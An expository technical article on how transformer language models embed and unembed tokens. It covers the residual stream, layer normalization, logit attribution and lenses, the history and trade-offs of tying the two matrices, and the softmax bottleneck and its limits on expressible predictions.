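# Embedding, unembedding and the direct path in transformers

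## What embedding and unembedding do in a transformer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. The network's layers compute only with vectors (lists of numbers), so the model needs a conversion at each end. The embedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vectors of its input tokens. The unembedding matrix, which programmers also call the LM head, turns the last vector the network computes into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

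Much of the research on these two matrices uses GPT-2 small, the smallest of four models that OpenAI described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The model has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so the model can take in any string, and adds frequent sequences of bytes. A matrix with one vector per token has about 38.6 million entries, nearly a third of the model's 124 million parameters. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists as the default setting, but many other models learn two separate matrices.

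### From a token to the residual stream

Let d be the model's width (768 in GPT-2 small) and V the vocabulary size (50,257). Vectors are columns. The embedding matrix W_E is d by V, with one column per token, and the unembedding matrix W_U is V by d, with one row per token. A token enters as a vector t of V numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The product W_E t is that token's column of W_E, so the multiplication amounts to a lookup.

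*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this convention, and most of the vocabulary here comes from that paper. Other papers, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), write vectors as rows and multiply from the right, so their matrices are the transposes of the ones used here. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes, flags this difference as confusing for mathematicians.

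GPT-2 adds to the token's vector a second learned vector that encodes its position in the text. The sum is the first state of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at every token position. Each layer, counting from zero, changes the total twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (a small feed-forward network):

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

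Both steps only add to the stream, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all 144 attention heads (12 in each layer) and all 12 MLPs. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the current vector by its input weights, and "writes to" it when it adds its output. To delete something from the stream, a component has to add the negative of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. They also found that in wide models the embedding and unembedding vectors are concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the d dimensions, which leaves the others for layers to pass information to one another.

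An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by an output matrix. Each number between the two matrices is a neuron, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own column of the output matrix to the stream, so only the size of what it adds can vary and, with some nonlinear functions, the sign.

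Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At position i, a head adds up transformed copies of the vectors at positions j up to and including i:

output at i = sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j

The weights A_ij come from applying a softmax (defined below) to the scores x_iᵀ W_QK x_j divided by the square root of the head's width. W_QK belongs to the QK circuit, which determines the positions the head attends to. W_OV belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends to a token. Elhage and colleagues extended both circuits to the vocabulary. For a head in the first layer, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives an attention score for every pair of tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Each of these tables has about 2.5 billion entries.

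Such tables have far less freedom than their size suggests, and rank measures this limit. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent columns it has, meaning columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. A head in GPT-2 small passes everything through 64 dimensions, so its table of 2.5 billion entries has rank at most 64. The same rule limits the rank of W_U W_E, the matrix of the direct path from embedding to unembedding that skips every layer, to at most 768. Rank is a rough measure, since a matrix can have full rank and still shrink some directions almost to nothing.

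### From the final vector to probabilities

After the last layer the model normalizes the stream, in a way described below, and multiplies the result y by W_U. This gives V scores, the logits. The logit of token v is the dot product of y with row v of W_U, the token's unembedding vector w_v:

logit(v) = w_v · y

A token scores high when its unembedding vector is long and points in roughly the same direction as y. Despite its name, the unembedding matrix W_U need not undo W_E, because W_E represents the token the model has just read and W_U scores the tokens that may come next.

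The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 100 to all three logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. So a logit has no meaning on its own, and only differences between logits count:

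log(p_a / p_b) = logit(a) − logit(b) = (w_a − w_b) · y

To favour token a over token b, a component must write a vector that has a positive dot product with w_a − w_b. A component can raise a token's logit and still lower its probability if it raises competing logits more. Adding the same vector to every row of W_U shifts all logits equally and changes no prediction, so the unembedding vectors are meaningful only up to a common offset.

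Scaling the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 sharpens the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while halving the original logits flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The tokens stay in the same order, but the model's confidence changes. Normalization therefore matters because it affects the scale of the logits.

### How layer normalization rescales the stream

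GPT-2 applies layer normalization to the input of every attention layer and every MLP, and once more before W_U. The operation takes a vector x, subtracts the mean μ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight in γ and adds a learned vector β:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe the part before γ and β as two geometric steps. The first removes the component of x along the all-ones vector, and the second scales what remains to length √d, about 27.7 in GPT-2 small. The Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that leaves out the first step. This seems to do them little harm, because in the seven models that Gupta and colleagues measured, the vectors had on average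 almost no component in that direction anyway.

The same measurements show that the residual stream vector grows longer with depth as layers add to it, and that normalization rescales it to a standard length each time. A contribution of fixed size therefore has less effect when the rest of the stream is long. This also means a component can affect the prediction by writing in a direction that W_U ignores. Its output adds nothing directly to any logit, but it lengthens the stream, which raises σ, the number normalization divides by, and shrinks the differences between all the logits.

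Most of layer normalization can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are both linear operations, so they can be merged into W_U, while β becomes a fixed bias on the logits. The merged W_U is then no longer the exact transpose of W_E, even in GPT-2. The division by σ remains, because σ differs between positions. Researchers usually record σ during a normal run and treat it as a constant. Each component's output then adds its own share to every logit, and multiplying that output by W_U to obtain the share is called direct logit attribution.

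Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this introduces. For every attention head of GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared the share of the correct token's logit attributed to the head with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and normalized again. The two differed by 49% of the average true effect. When they fine-tuned the model so that a fixed number could replace σ, the gap fell to zero, as the algebra requires. The frozen shares in an ordinary GPT-2 still add up to its logits, but they are wrong, often by a lot, as estimates of what would happen without the component.

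### Direct effects, indirect effects and ways to measure them

A component's output reaches the logits by more than one route. In a model with a single layer, leaving normalization aside and writing x for the starting vector and a for the attention output, the logits are

W_U x + W_U a + W_U MLP(x + a)

The attention output has a direct effect, given by the second term, and an indirect effect through the MLP in the third term. In a deeper model, an early layer's output affects every later layer, so we may learn little about the early layer's function by multiplying its output by W_U. The last MLP has only a direct effect. Multiplying by W_U is therefore mostly useful for studying late components.

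Researchers capture both kinds of effect by intervening on a component. In mean ablation, they replace the component's output with its average over many inputs, run the rest of the model, and compare predictions. Replacing the output with zeros is simpler, but as Ferrando and colleagues note, it can push later layers into a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Even a careful ablation can understate a component's role, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

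Two measures serve for comparing predictions. Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Guessing evenly among 50,257 tokens would score 10.8; GPT-2 small scored 3.1 on a sample of web text in the tests by Baroni and colleagues. KL divergence compares two whole distributions p and q:

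KL(p ‖ q) = sum over v of p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero only when they are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. An ablation can produce a sizeable KL divergence from the intact model but barely change the loss, if it improves predictions on some tokens about as much as it worsens them on others.

The unembedding can also be used to inspect a model's intermediate layers. The logit lens applies the final normalization and W_U to the residual stream after some layer to get a prediction, as if all later layers had added nothing. On GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. They are less reliable on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more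 than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the average logit lens prediction and the average final prediction was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. W_U can decode early states incorrectly because later layers add vectors that are not zero on average, and because the directions that carry information drift with depth.

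Their tuned lens corrects for both. For each layer, it learns a d by d matrix and an offset vector and applies them to the stream before the final normalization and W_U. Training minimizes the KL divergence from the model's own final prediction, not the error in guessing the real next token, so it does little to make the correction learn things that the model itself does not compute. Belrose and colleagues got much less biased readings this way. A poor logit-lens reading at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer holds no prediction.

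Researchers have used these tools to study whether one matrix can both embed and unembed tokens well, and how much 768 dimensions restrict a prediction over 50,257 tokens. They have also studied what the direct path computes by itself, and whether the first layers replace a token's embedding with something more useful for later layers. Near the output, they have looked for the directions in which a late layer must write to change the prediction, and have tried to explain why some heads and neurons there mainly lower tokens' logits.

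## Why models came to share one matrix for input and output

GPT-2's use of a shared matrix comes from recurrent networks, the standard language models before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a state vector after each, but it embeds and unembeds words as a transformer does. The embeddings are tied when one matrix is used for both embedding and unembedding, so that W_U is the transpose of W_E, and untied when the model learns a separate matrix for each. A few early models had tied embeddings by design, but no one tested how tying affects a model's predictions until 2016, when two groups did so independently.

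### The case for tying in recurrent models

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, started from the observation that both matrices should give similar words similar vectors. The network should react similarly to synonyms, which calls for similar embedding vectors, and it should give interchangeable words similar scores, which calls for similar unembedding vectors.

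Their second argument concerns how often training changes each vector. At each position in the text, an untied model's embedding matrix gets an update to only one vector, that of the word just read. The unembedding matrix gets an update to all of them, because the softmax compares every word with every other. The gradient of the loss for the unembedding vector w_v is

(p(v) − c_v) y

where y is the network's last vector, p(v) is the predicted probability of word v, and c_v is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for the rest. A rare word's embedding vector therefore changes only a few times in a whole training run, whereas in a tied model it changes at every position.

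Press and Wolf tested tying, the use of one matrix for both input and output, on LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. They used the Penn Treebank, which has about 0.9 million training words and a vocabulary of 10,000, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 78 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 78 words. In their large model, tying lowered test perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3 and cut the number of parameters from 66 million to 51 million. Perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so at least part of the gain came from less overfitting. In translation models, tying the decoder's two matrices removed about 28% of the parameters and left translation quality roughly unchanged.

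Tying harmed word2vec, a model that learns word vectors by predicting each word's neighbours and has no layers between its two matrices. With a shared matrix, a word's score as its own neighbour is the squared length of its vector. Words seldom appear next to themselves, so training pushes that length towards zero. On one benchmark, tying lowered the correlation between the model's word similarities and human judgements from 0.66 to 0.50. An LSTM has layers between the two matrices, which remove this conflict. Some of it returns in the direct path of a tied transformer, which favours repeating the current token.

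Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, arrived at tying through a change to the loss. Cross-entropy gives no credit for a near miss: if the next word is "sofa", probability placed on "couch" counts for no more than probability placed on "seven". Inan and colleagues added a second term that treats similar words as nearly correct. Let u be the embedding vector of the correct next word. Its dot products with all the embedding vectors, divided by a constant τ (the temperature), give a target that spreads probability over similar words:

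target = softmax(W_Eᵀ u / τ)

The added term is the KL divergence between this target and the model's prediction at the same temperature, softmax(W_U y / τ). When τ is large, the numbers inside both softmaxes are small, and exp(x) is close to 1 + x. The gradient of the added term with respect to the logits is then proportional to

W_U y − W_Eᵀ u

If training brings this term to zero, W_U y equals W_Eᵀ u for every training example. If enough of the vectors y are linearly independent, the columns of W_U span the same space as the columns of W_Eᵀ, so W_U = W_Eᵀ A for some d by d matrix A. The rest of the network can learn to multiply by A before the output, so a separate W_U is unnecessary.

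The derivation assumes that the model trains on the added term alone and fits it perfectly. In a small experiment, Inan and colleagues measured the distance between the two spaces on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (orthogonal). The distance was about 0.06 with only the added term but almost 1 with ordinary cross-entropy. The theory therefore gives little reason to tie the matrices in a model that trains on ordinary cross-entropy, as GPT-2 does. The evidence for tying them in such models came from experiments. The table shows the test perplexities that Inan and colleagues obtained with LSTMs of 200, 650 and 1,500 units.

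| Text and model size | Untied | Added loss only | Tying only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, small | 87.3 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 82.7 |
| Penn Treebank, medium | 77.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| Penn Treebank, large | 72.6 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| WikiText-2, small | 105.9 | 103.8 | 100.5 | 98.9 |
| WikiText-2, medium | 95.3 | 93.1 | 87.7 | 87.0 |

Tying alone helped in every case, and the added loss helped little more in the larger networks. Transformer developers kept the tying but not the added loss. BERT, Google's 2018 model that fills in masked words, tied its embeddings, as did GPT-2 and later Meta's OPT models.

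### How many parameters tying saves

Tying removes one matrix of V × d parameters. Without tying, GPT-2 small would have about 163 million parameters instead of 124 million. In Press and Wolf's large LSTM, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1,500-dimensional embeddings, tying removes 15 million parameters, reducing the total from 66 million to 51 million.

The Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI have untied embeddings at every size, so we can easily compare how much sharing one matrix would save at different scales. Each embedding and unembedding matrix in the models below holds 50,304 vectors, some of them unused padding. The parameter totals come from *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026).

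| Model | Width d | V × d | All parameters | Share that tying would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 25.8M | 70.4M | 37% |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 38.6M | 162.3M | 24% |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 51.5M | 405.3M | 13% |
| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 103.0M | 1,011.8M | 10% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 128.8M | 2,775.2M | 5% |

The two matrices together make up 73% of Pythia 70M and 9% of Pythia 2.8B. Lopardo and colleagues give the second figure as about 7% in one passage, which does not fit their totals. The share falls because V × d grows in proportion to the width, while each layer has roughly 12d² parameters and larger models also have more layers. The six layers of Pythia 70M hold about 19 million parameters, fewer than a single embedding matrix, while the 32 layers of Pythia 2.8B hold about 2.5 billion.

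Tying saves memory but hardly any computation, because the model must still multiply its last vector by all of W_U. In *onóna*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 142-million-parameter model at 614,000 tokens per second with tied embeddings and 616,000 without.

### Why larger models went back to two matrices

In *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*, Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) made the first detailed challenge to tying in transformers. They worked with multilingual versions of BERT, in which the embedding matrix holds about half or more of all parameters because the vocabularies are large. Users of such models normally discard the unembedding matrix after pre-training and fine-tune the rest for a task such as question answering, so a separate unembedding matrix adds no parameters to the fine-tuned model.

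Untying the matrices alone raised the average score on a set of multilingual tasks only from 62.3 to 62.7, and scores on two of the six tasks fell slightly. The larger benefit was that the two matrices no longer needed the same width. Chung and colleagues cut the embedding vectors from 768 to 128 numbers, added a learned projection to the width of the layers, and used the saved parameters for more layers. The average rose to 66.2, with almost the same number of parameters in fine-tuning as the tied baseline. Wider unembedding vectors also helped, even though the unembedding matrix was discarded before fine-tuning. With the embedding width fixed at 128, raising the output width from 128 to 768 and then to 3,072 lifted the average from 56.6 to 60.2 and then to 61.8. The 0.4-point gain from untying alone is weak evidence that tying harms transformers, though later papers cite this work for that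 claim. The results also apply less directly to models that generate text, because those models must keep their unembedding matrix.

Whether current models tie the two matrices depends mostly on their size. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists tied embeddings for the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings for those with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied, as are the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 at every size. Shravan's *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the families that still tie, and these include many small models. This pattern fits the arithmetic above, since a second matrix adds a large share of the parameters only in a small model. There are exceptions, such as Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which is untied at a size where Qwen3 ties.

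*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent count. Of 291 repositories of downloadable models examined in November 2026, 101 were tied and 190 untied. Some repositories are copies or fine-tuned versions of others, so the count is a better measure of which models are in circulation than of how often developers choose each design.

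Liu and colleagues also found a side effect of untying that follows from Press and Wolf's update argument. If a token never occurs in the training text, its embedding vector in an untied model never receives a gradient. Most training recipes also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so the vector shrinks towards zero. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an untied model whose training data is public, 250 such vectors had shrunk to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹². Of the untied models in the survey, 35% had near-zero vectors for tokens that real text can produce. None of the tied models did, because their embedding vectors are also used for unembedding and so receive a gradient at every step.

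These shrunken vectors usually do little harm in ordinary transformers, because the first attention layer adds information from earlier tokens. In some newer designs that replace attention with gated recurrence, a single token with such a vector can make the gradients so large that the training software discards the whole update. Developers can prevent the shrinkage by exempting the embedding matrix from weight decay, as OLMo 2's developers did.

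### Untying has not paid off in small controlled tests

Comparisons between released models cannot isolate the effect of tying, because the models also differ in size, data and much else. In a controlled test reported in *Leviathan*, Batley and Saha (2026) trained tied and untied models with identical layers on the same 8.4 billion tokens, using a vocabulary of about 200,000. The tied model had 407 million parameters and reached a validation loss (cross-entropy on text held out from training) of 2.784. The untied model had 611 million parameters and reached 2.801, which corresponds to a perplexity nearly 2% higher.

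A third model, Leviathan, did better than both, with a loss of 2.724. It has a separate unembedding matrix but no embedding table. It writes each token's number as three digits in base 59, looks up a short vector for each digit, adds the three vectors, and passes the sum through learned smooth functions to produce the embedding. This takes about 2 million parameters, while a table would need 205 million. Tokens that share a digit share parameters, so a rare token benefits from training on common ones, and the gains over the tied model were largest for rare tokens. Compression alone doesn't explain the result, because a model with a simpler compressed embedding of the same size, also with a separate unembedding matrix, reached only 2.807.

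Luo and colleagues also found that untying raised the loss at equal numbers of training tokens, by 0.009 in a model of 142 million parameters and by 0.003 in one of 330 million. These differences are too small to show that untying does harm, since two runs of the smaller tied model that differed only in their random seed had losses 0.008 apart. But the second matrix added parameters without visibly lowering the loss, whereas adding four layers to the larger tied model lowered its loss by 0.017.

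The results may not hold for the models that developers untie. In Batley and Saha's test, the untied model's disadvantage shrank from 0.178 early in training to 0.017 at the end, and training stopped at about 21 tokens per parameter of the tied model. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter, which gives an untied embedding matrix that learns slowly far more time to catch up.

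We also can't infer from these losses what a shared matrix has learned. Untying adds parameters, gives rare tokens' embedding vectors fewer updates, and lets each matrix specialize, and the loss combines all of these effects. Similar losses with and without tying could therefore mean that specialization doesn't help, or that it helps only enough to offset a slower start to training. And if a shared matrix mainly suits the output, the first layers can turn its vectors into something more useful, so the final loss may barely change.

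Embedding and unembedding seem to be different jobs, since *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely orthogonal in several untied models. Press and Wolf tested which of the two matrices a shared matrix resembles by comparing the distances between pairs of words in each. In their large LSTM, distances in the tied matrix had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those in the untied model's unembedding matrix and 0.45 with those in its embedding matrix. Chung and colleagues reported the opposite for multilingual BERT. On tests of word similarity, the tied matrix scored about as well as the separate embedding matrix, and the separate unembedding matrix scored lower. This evidence is less direct, because two matrices can earn similar scores with quite different vectors. Lopardo and colleagues compared the matrices directly in transformers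 that predict the next token and found, like Press and Wolf, that the tied matrix is more similar to the unembedding matrix.

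## How a model's width limits the predictions it can express

An unembedding matrix has far more rows than columns, whether or not it is tied to the embedding. GPT-2 small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so most combinations of logits are impossible whatever the layers compute. Yang, Dai and colleagues named this limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) and argued that it keeps language models from predicting text as well as they could. The mathematics is simple and undisputed, but the limit seems to do less harm than they expected.

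### Why the logits have low rank

Take N contexts and place the model's final vectors side by side as the columns of a d by N matrix Y. Multiplying by W_U gives the logits for all the contexts at once:

L = W_U Y

L has one row per token and one column per context. Each column of L is a weighted sum of the d columns of W_U, so the rank of L is at most d, however many contexts we include.

The softmax adds at most one to this. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials, and within a context this second number is the same for every token. Let z hold these numbers for the N contexts, and let **1** be a column of V ones. Then

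log P = L − **1** zᵀ

Every column of log P is a weighted sum of the d columns of W_U and the column of ones, so the rank of log P is at most d + 1. For GPT-2 small, this limit is 769. If we know the log-probabilities of 769 suitably chosen tokens, we can use W_U to calculate those of the other 49,488.

Let P* be the matrix of true probabilities of each next token in each context. Yang and colleagues assume that none of them is zero, so that the logarithms exist. If log P* has a rank above d + 1, every model of width d gives a wrong distribution in at least one context, even if its layers can compute any function. If the rank is d or less, a flexible enough network could match all the distributions exactly. The argument needs only a finite set of contexts, so it also covers a language with infinitely many contexts. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) extends this kind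 of analysis from single tokens to whole continuations.

No one can measure the rank of log P*, because no one knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues gave informal reasons to think that the rank is high. "North" is often followed by "korea" in international news but seldom in a textbook on American history, and a language has a great many such dependencies on context. If the rank were a few hundred, every next-word distribution could be built as a weighted sum of a few hundred basic patterns, but linguists know of no such set.

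These reasons make a high rank plausible, but a high rank need not harm the model's predictions much, since a matrix of rank 50,000 can be very close to one of rank 769. The harm depends on the error of the best low-rank approximation.

### Mixing several softmaxes

The remedy that Yang and colleagues proposed is to compute K different final vectors for each context, apply the softmax to each, and average the resulting probabilities:

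p(v) = sum over k of π_k softmax(W_U y_k)_v

The K vectors share one W_U, and the network also computes the weights π_k, which sum to 1. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is not linear, so the rank argument no longer applies. Averaging the vectors before a single softmax would not remove the rank limit, because the average is also a vector of width d.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" reports that adding a mixture of softmaxes to a well-tuned LSTM, with about the same number of parameters, lowered test perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 on the Penn Treebank and from 65.8 to 61.5 on WikiText-2. On a corpus of a billion words, where overfitting is unlikely, it fell from 42.8 to 37.1. Training perplexity fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the mixture lets the model express more and does not merely regularize it. The mixture brought no improvement in character-level models, where the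 vocabulary is small enough for the rank limit not to matter.

Yang and colleagues also estimated the rank of log P on the Penn Treebank, where the rank can be at most 10,000, the number of words in the vocabulary. The perplexities below were measured on the test text, before a final round of fine-tuning.

| Output layer | Rank of log P | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax | 400 | 58.95 |
| Mixture of 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
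| Mixture of 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| Mixture of 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| Mixture of 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| Mixture of 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

They read these figures as strong support for the theory because rank and performance rise together, but the gains are not proportional. Going from one softmax to three multiplies the rank by 16 and lowers perplexity by 0.33, while going from ten to fifteen adds only 8 to the rank and lowers perplexity by 0.36. The first comparison is rough because the single-softmax model has a different width and other settings. The mixture clearly helped these LSTMs, but it is less clear that it helped by raising the rank.

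Training usually took two to three times as long with a mixture of up to 15 softmaxes, and nearly all transformers have kept the single softmax. Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019) proposed instead to pass each logit through a learned monotonic function, in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*. This function also breaks the linearity that the rank argument depends on.

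*MultiHashFormer* (Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras, 2026) changes the output layer more thoroughly. It gives each token a signature of three or four code numbers, which the model predicts one after another. A token's score is the sum of three or four dot products with different vectors. But each vector differs from the previous one only by an update that passes through 64 dimensions, so the rank limit rises only from d to d + 128 or d + 192. With about a billion parameters and three code numbers, the model correctly completed 35.8% of the passages in a standard word-prediction test, against 30.4% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The design also changes how tokens enter the model and lets them share parameters, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of rank alone.

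### Tokens that can never rank first

Low width can even prevent a token from ever being the single most likely prediction. Suppose d = 1 and the tokens A, B and C have unembedding values −1, 0.2 and 1. For a final value y, their logits are −y, 0.2y and y. C has the highest logit when y is positive, A has the highest when y is negative, and all three tie when y = 0. Only two of the six possible orderings of the tokens can therefore occur, and B never ranks first alone. B's probability peaks at 0.338, when y is about 0.2 and C's probability is 0.397.

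In more dimensions, the tokens at risk are those whose unembedding vectors lie inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions this could be a token inside a triangle formed by three others. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved that some token on the hull always has at least as high a probability as a token inside it. We can see this by writing the inner token's vector as a weighted average of other tokens' vectors:

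w_t = sum over i of λ_i w_i

where the weights λ_i are not negative and sum to 1. Taking the dot product with y shows that the logit of t is the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The probability of t therefore never exceeds one half in any context. In the small example, 0.2 is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1.

A mixture of softmaxes still can't make one of these tokens more probable than every other token. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so within each softmax the probability of t is at most the λ-weighted average of the other tokens' probabilities. Averaging over several softmaxes preserves this inequality, so some other token is always at least as probable as t. Applying an increasing function to every logit doesn't help either, because it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. A separate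 bias for each token can make such a token the most probable. For instance, adding 1 to B's logit in the example gives B a probability of 0.58 at y = 0.

Demeter and colleagues looked for inner words in small recurrent models trained on WikiText-2. Computing the hull exactly was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate test. They then took the highest probability that each of the 500 best-scoring inner words received on the training text. In models with a mixture of softmaxes, these maxima averaged 0.4% at width 50, 8.6% at width 100 and 40% at width 200, compared with 77%, 93% and 97% for words outside the inner set. The 40% average is close to the theoretical ceiling of 50% for inner words, so the test may have misclassified some words at width 200.

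The effect on overall performance was small even at width 100. In contexts likely to precede an inner word, Demeter and colleagues mixed in predictions based on counts of three-word sequences. This reduced the perplexity of inner words on the test text from 646 to 307, but reduced the perplexity of the whole text only from 67.4 to 67.0.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that also handles biases. Without biases, a token t can rank first if some vector y satisfies

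(w_i − w_t) · y < 0 for every other token i

Linear programming, a standard optimization method, either finds such a y or proves that none exists. It is slow for a large vocabulary, so Grivas and colleagues first ran a quick search. The search starts at y = w_t and, while some other token i ranks first, reflects y across the boundary where i and t tie. It soon finds a suitable y for most tokens, and only the rest need linear programming.

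A search for tokens that can never rank first found none in 7 language models. It found some in 13 of 143 translation models, but these tokens were rare and mostly noise in the vocabulary. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found no such token in two other transformer language models. Real models are wide enough, and their vectors spread out enough, to avoid the problem almost entirely.

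A model that can rank any token first may still be unable to produce most complete rankings of its vocabulary. Grivas and colleagues illustrate this with four tokens in two dimensions, where only 12 of the 24 possible orderings can occur. As y turns through a full circle, each pair of tokens swaps order twice, so V tokens allow V(V − 1) orderings as long as no two pairs tie at once. A similar count for 768 dimensions gives at most about 10^5,100 orderings of GPT-2's vocabulary, out of about 10^214,000 possible.

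### The top token needs only two dimensions

Two dimensions are enough to let any token rank first. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves this by placing the unembedding vectors at distinct points on a circle of radius 1. Setting y = α w_t, with α > 0, gives token t a logit of α. Every other token's logit is smaller, because it is α times the cosine of the angle between that token's vector and w_t. As α grows from zero, the probability of t rises continuously from 1/V towards 1, so some value of α gives the desired probability to any precision. The same W_U works in every context, so a model of width two or more can always rank the right token first with the right probability.

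The proof allows y to have any length, but final normalization fixes its length in a real model. One or two spare dimensions solve this, because putting more of that fixed length in a direction that W_U maps to zero makes the logits smaller.

Two dimensions would not work in practice, though in principle they let every token rank first. If GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were evenly spaced on the circle, neighbours would be so close together that y would need a length of about 100 million to give its favoured token a probability of one half. At that length, 32-bit arithmetic would round neighbouring tokens' logits to the same number. Random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so y would need a length of only about 11.

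Matching the top token fixes only one number in each distribution. On the circle, the next most likely tokens are the top token's neighbours in every context. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, study how many of the most likely tokens can have accurate probabilities at once. They prove that this number, m, can be rather large even if W_U is random rather than trained, and they support the bounds with experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derive upper limits on m for any trained matrix.

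We can find a simple upper limit by counting. The ratios between m probabilities give m − 1 linear equations for the d entries of y:

(w_i − w_1) · y = log(p_i / p_1)

If m − 1 is greater than d, no matrix can satisfy the equations for every choice of probabilities. Otherwise, the equations usually have a solution, but it also sets the logits of all the remaining tokens, some of which might be too high. In a wide model with well-spread vectors, a fairly short y can solve the equations, which keeps the other logits low.

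Greater width does not help if the vectors themselves depend on one another. Chang and McCallum found in 2022, as *Distribution Prompting* (2025) recounts, that linear dependencies such as those behind word analogies restrict the distributions a model can produce. Suppose that the difference between the vectors of "king" and "man" exactly equals the difference between those of "queen" and "woman". Then

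logit(king) + logit(woman) = logit(man) + logit(queen)

and so p(king) p(woman) = p(man) p(queen). If a context calls for "king" or "woman" with equal probability, neither can have more than 0.25, because "man" and "queen" together must have at least as much probability as the other two. In real models such equalities hold only approximately, so the restriction is softer, but it can affect even the two most likely tokens.

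A model of ordinary width can nearly always choose the right top token and give it the right probability, and it can usually do the same for a good number of tokens below it, but it cannot set all 50,257 probabilities in the distribution independently. Errors among the unlikely tokens matter little when a program picks only from the most likely ones, but they still affect the training loss whenever an unlikely token comes next. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites Basri and Jacobs, among others, as evidence that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice, although Basri and Jacobs's main result raises doubts about that.

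### How well low rank fits real text

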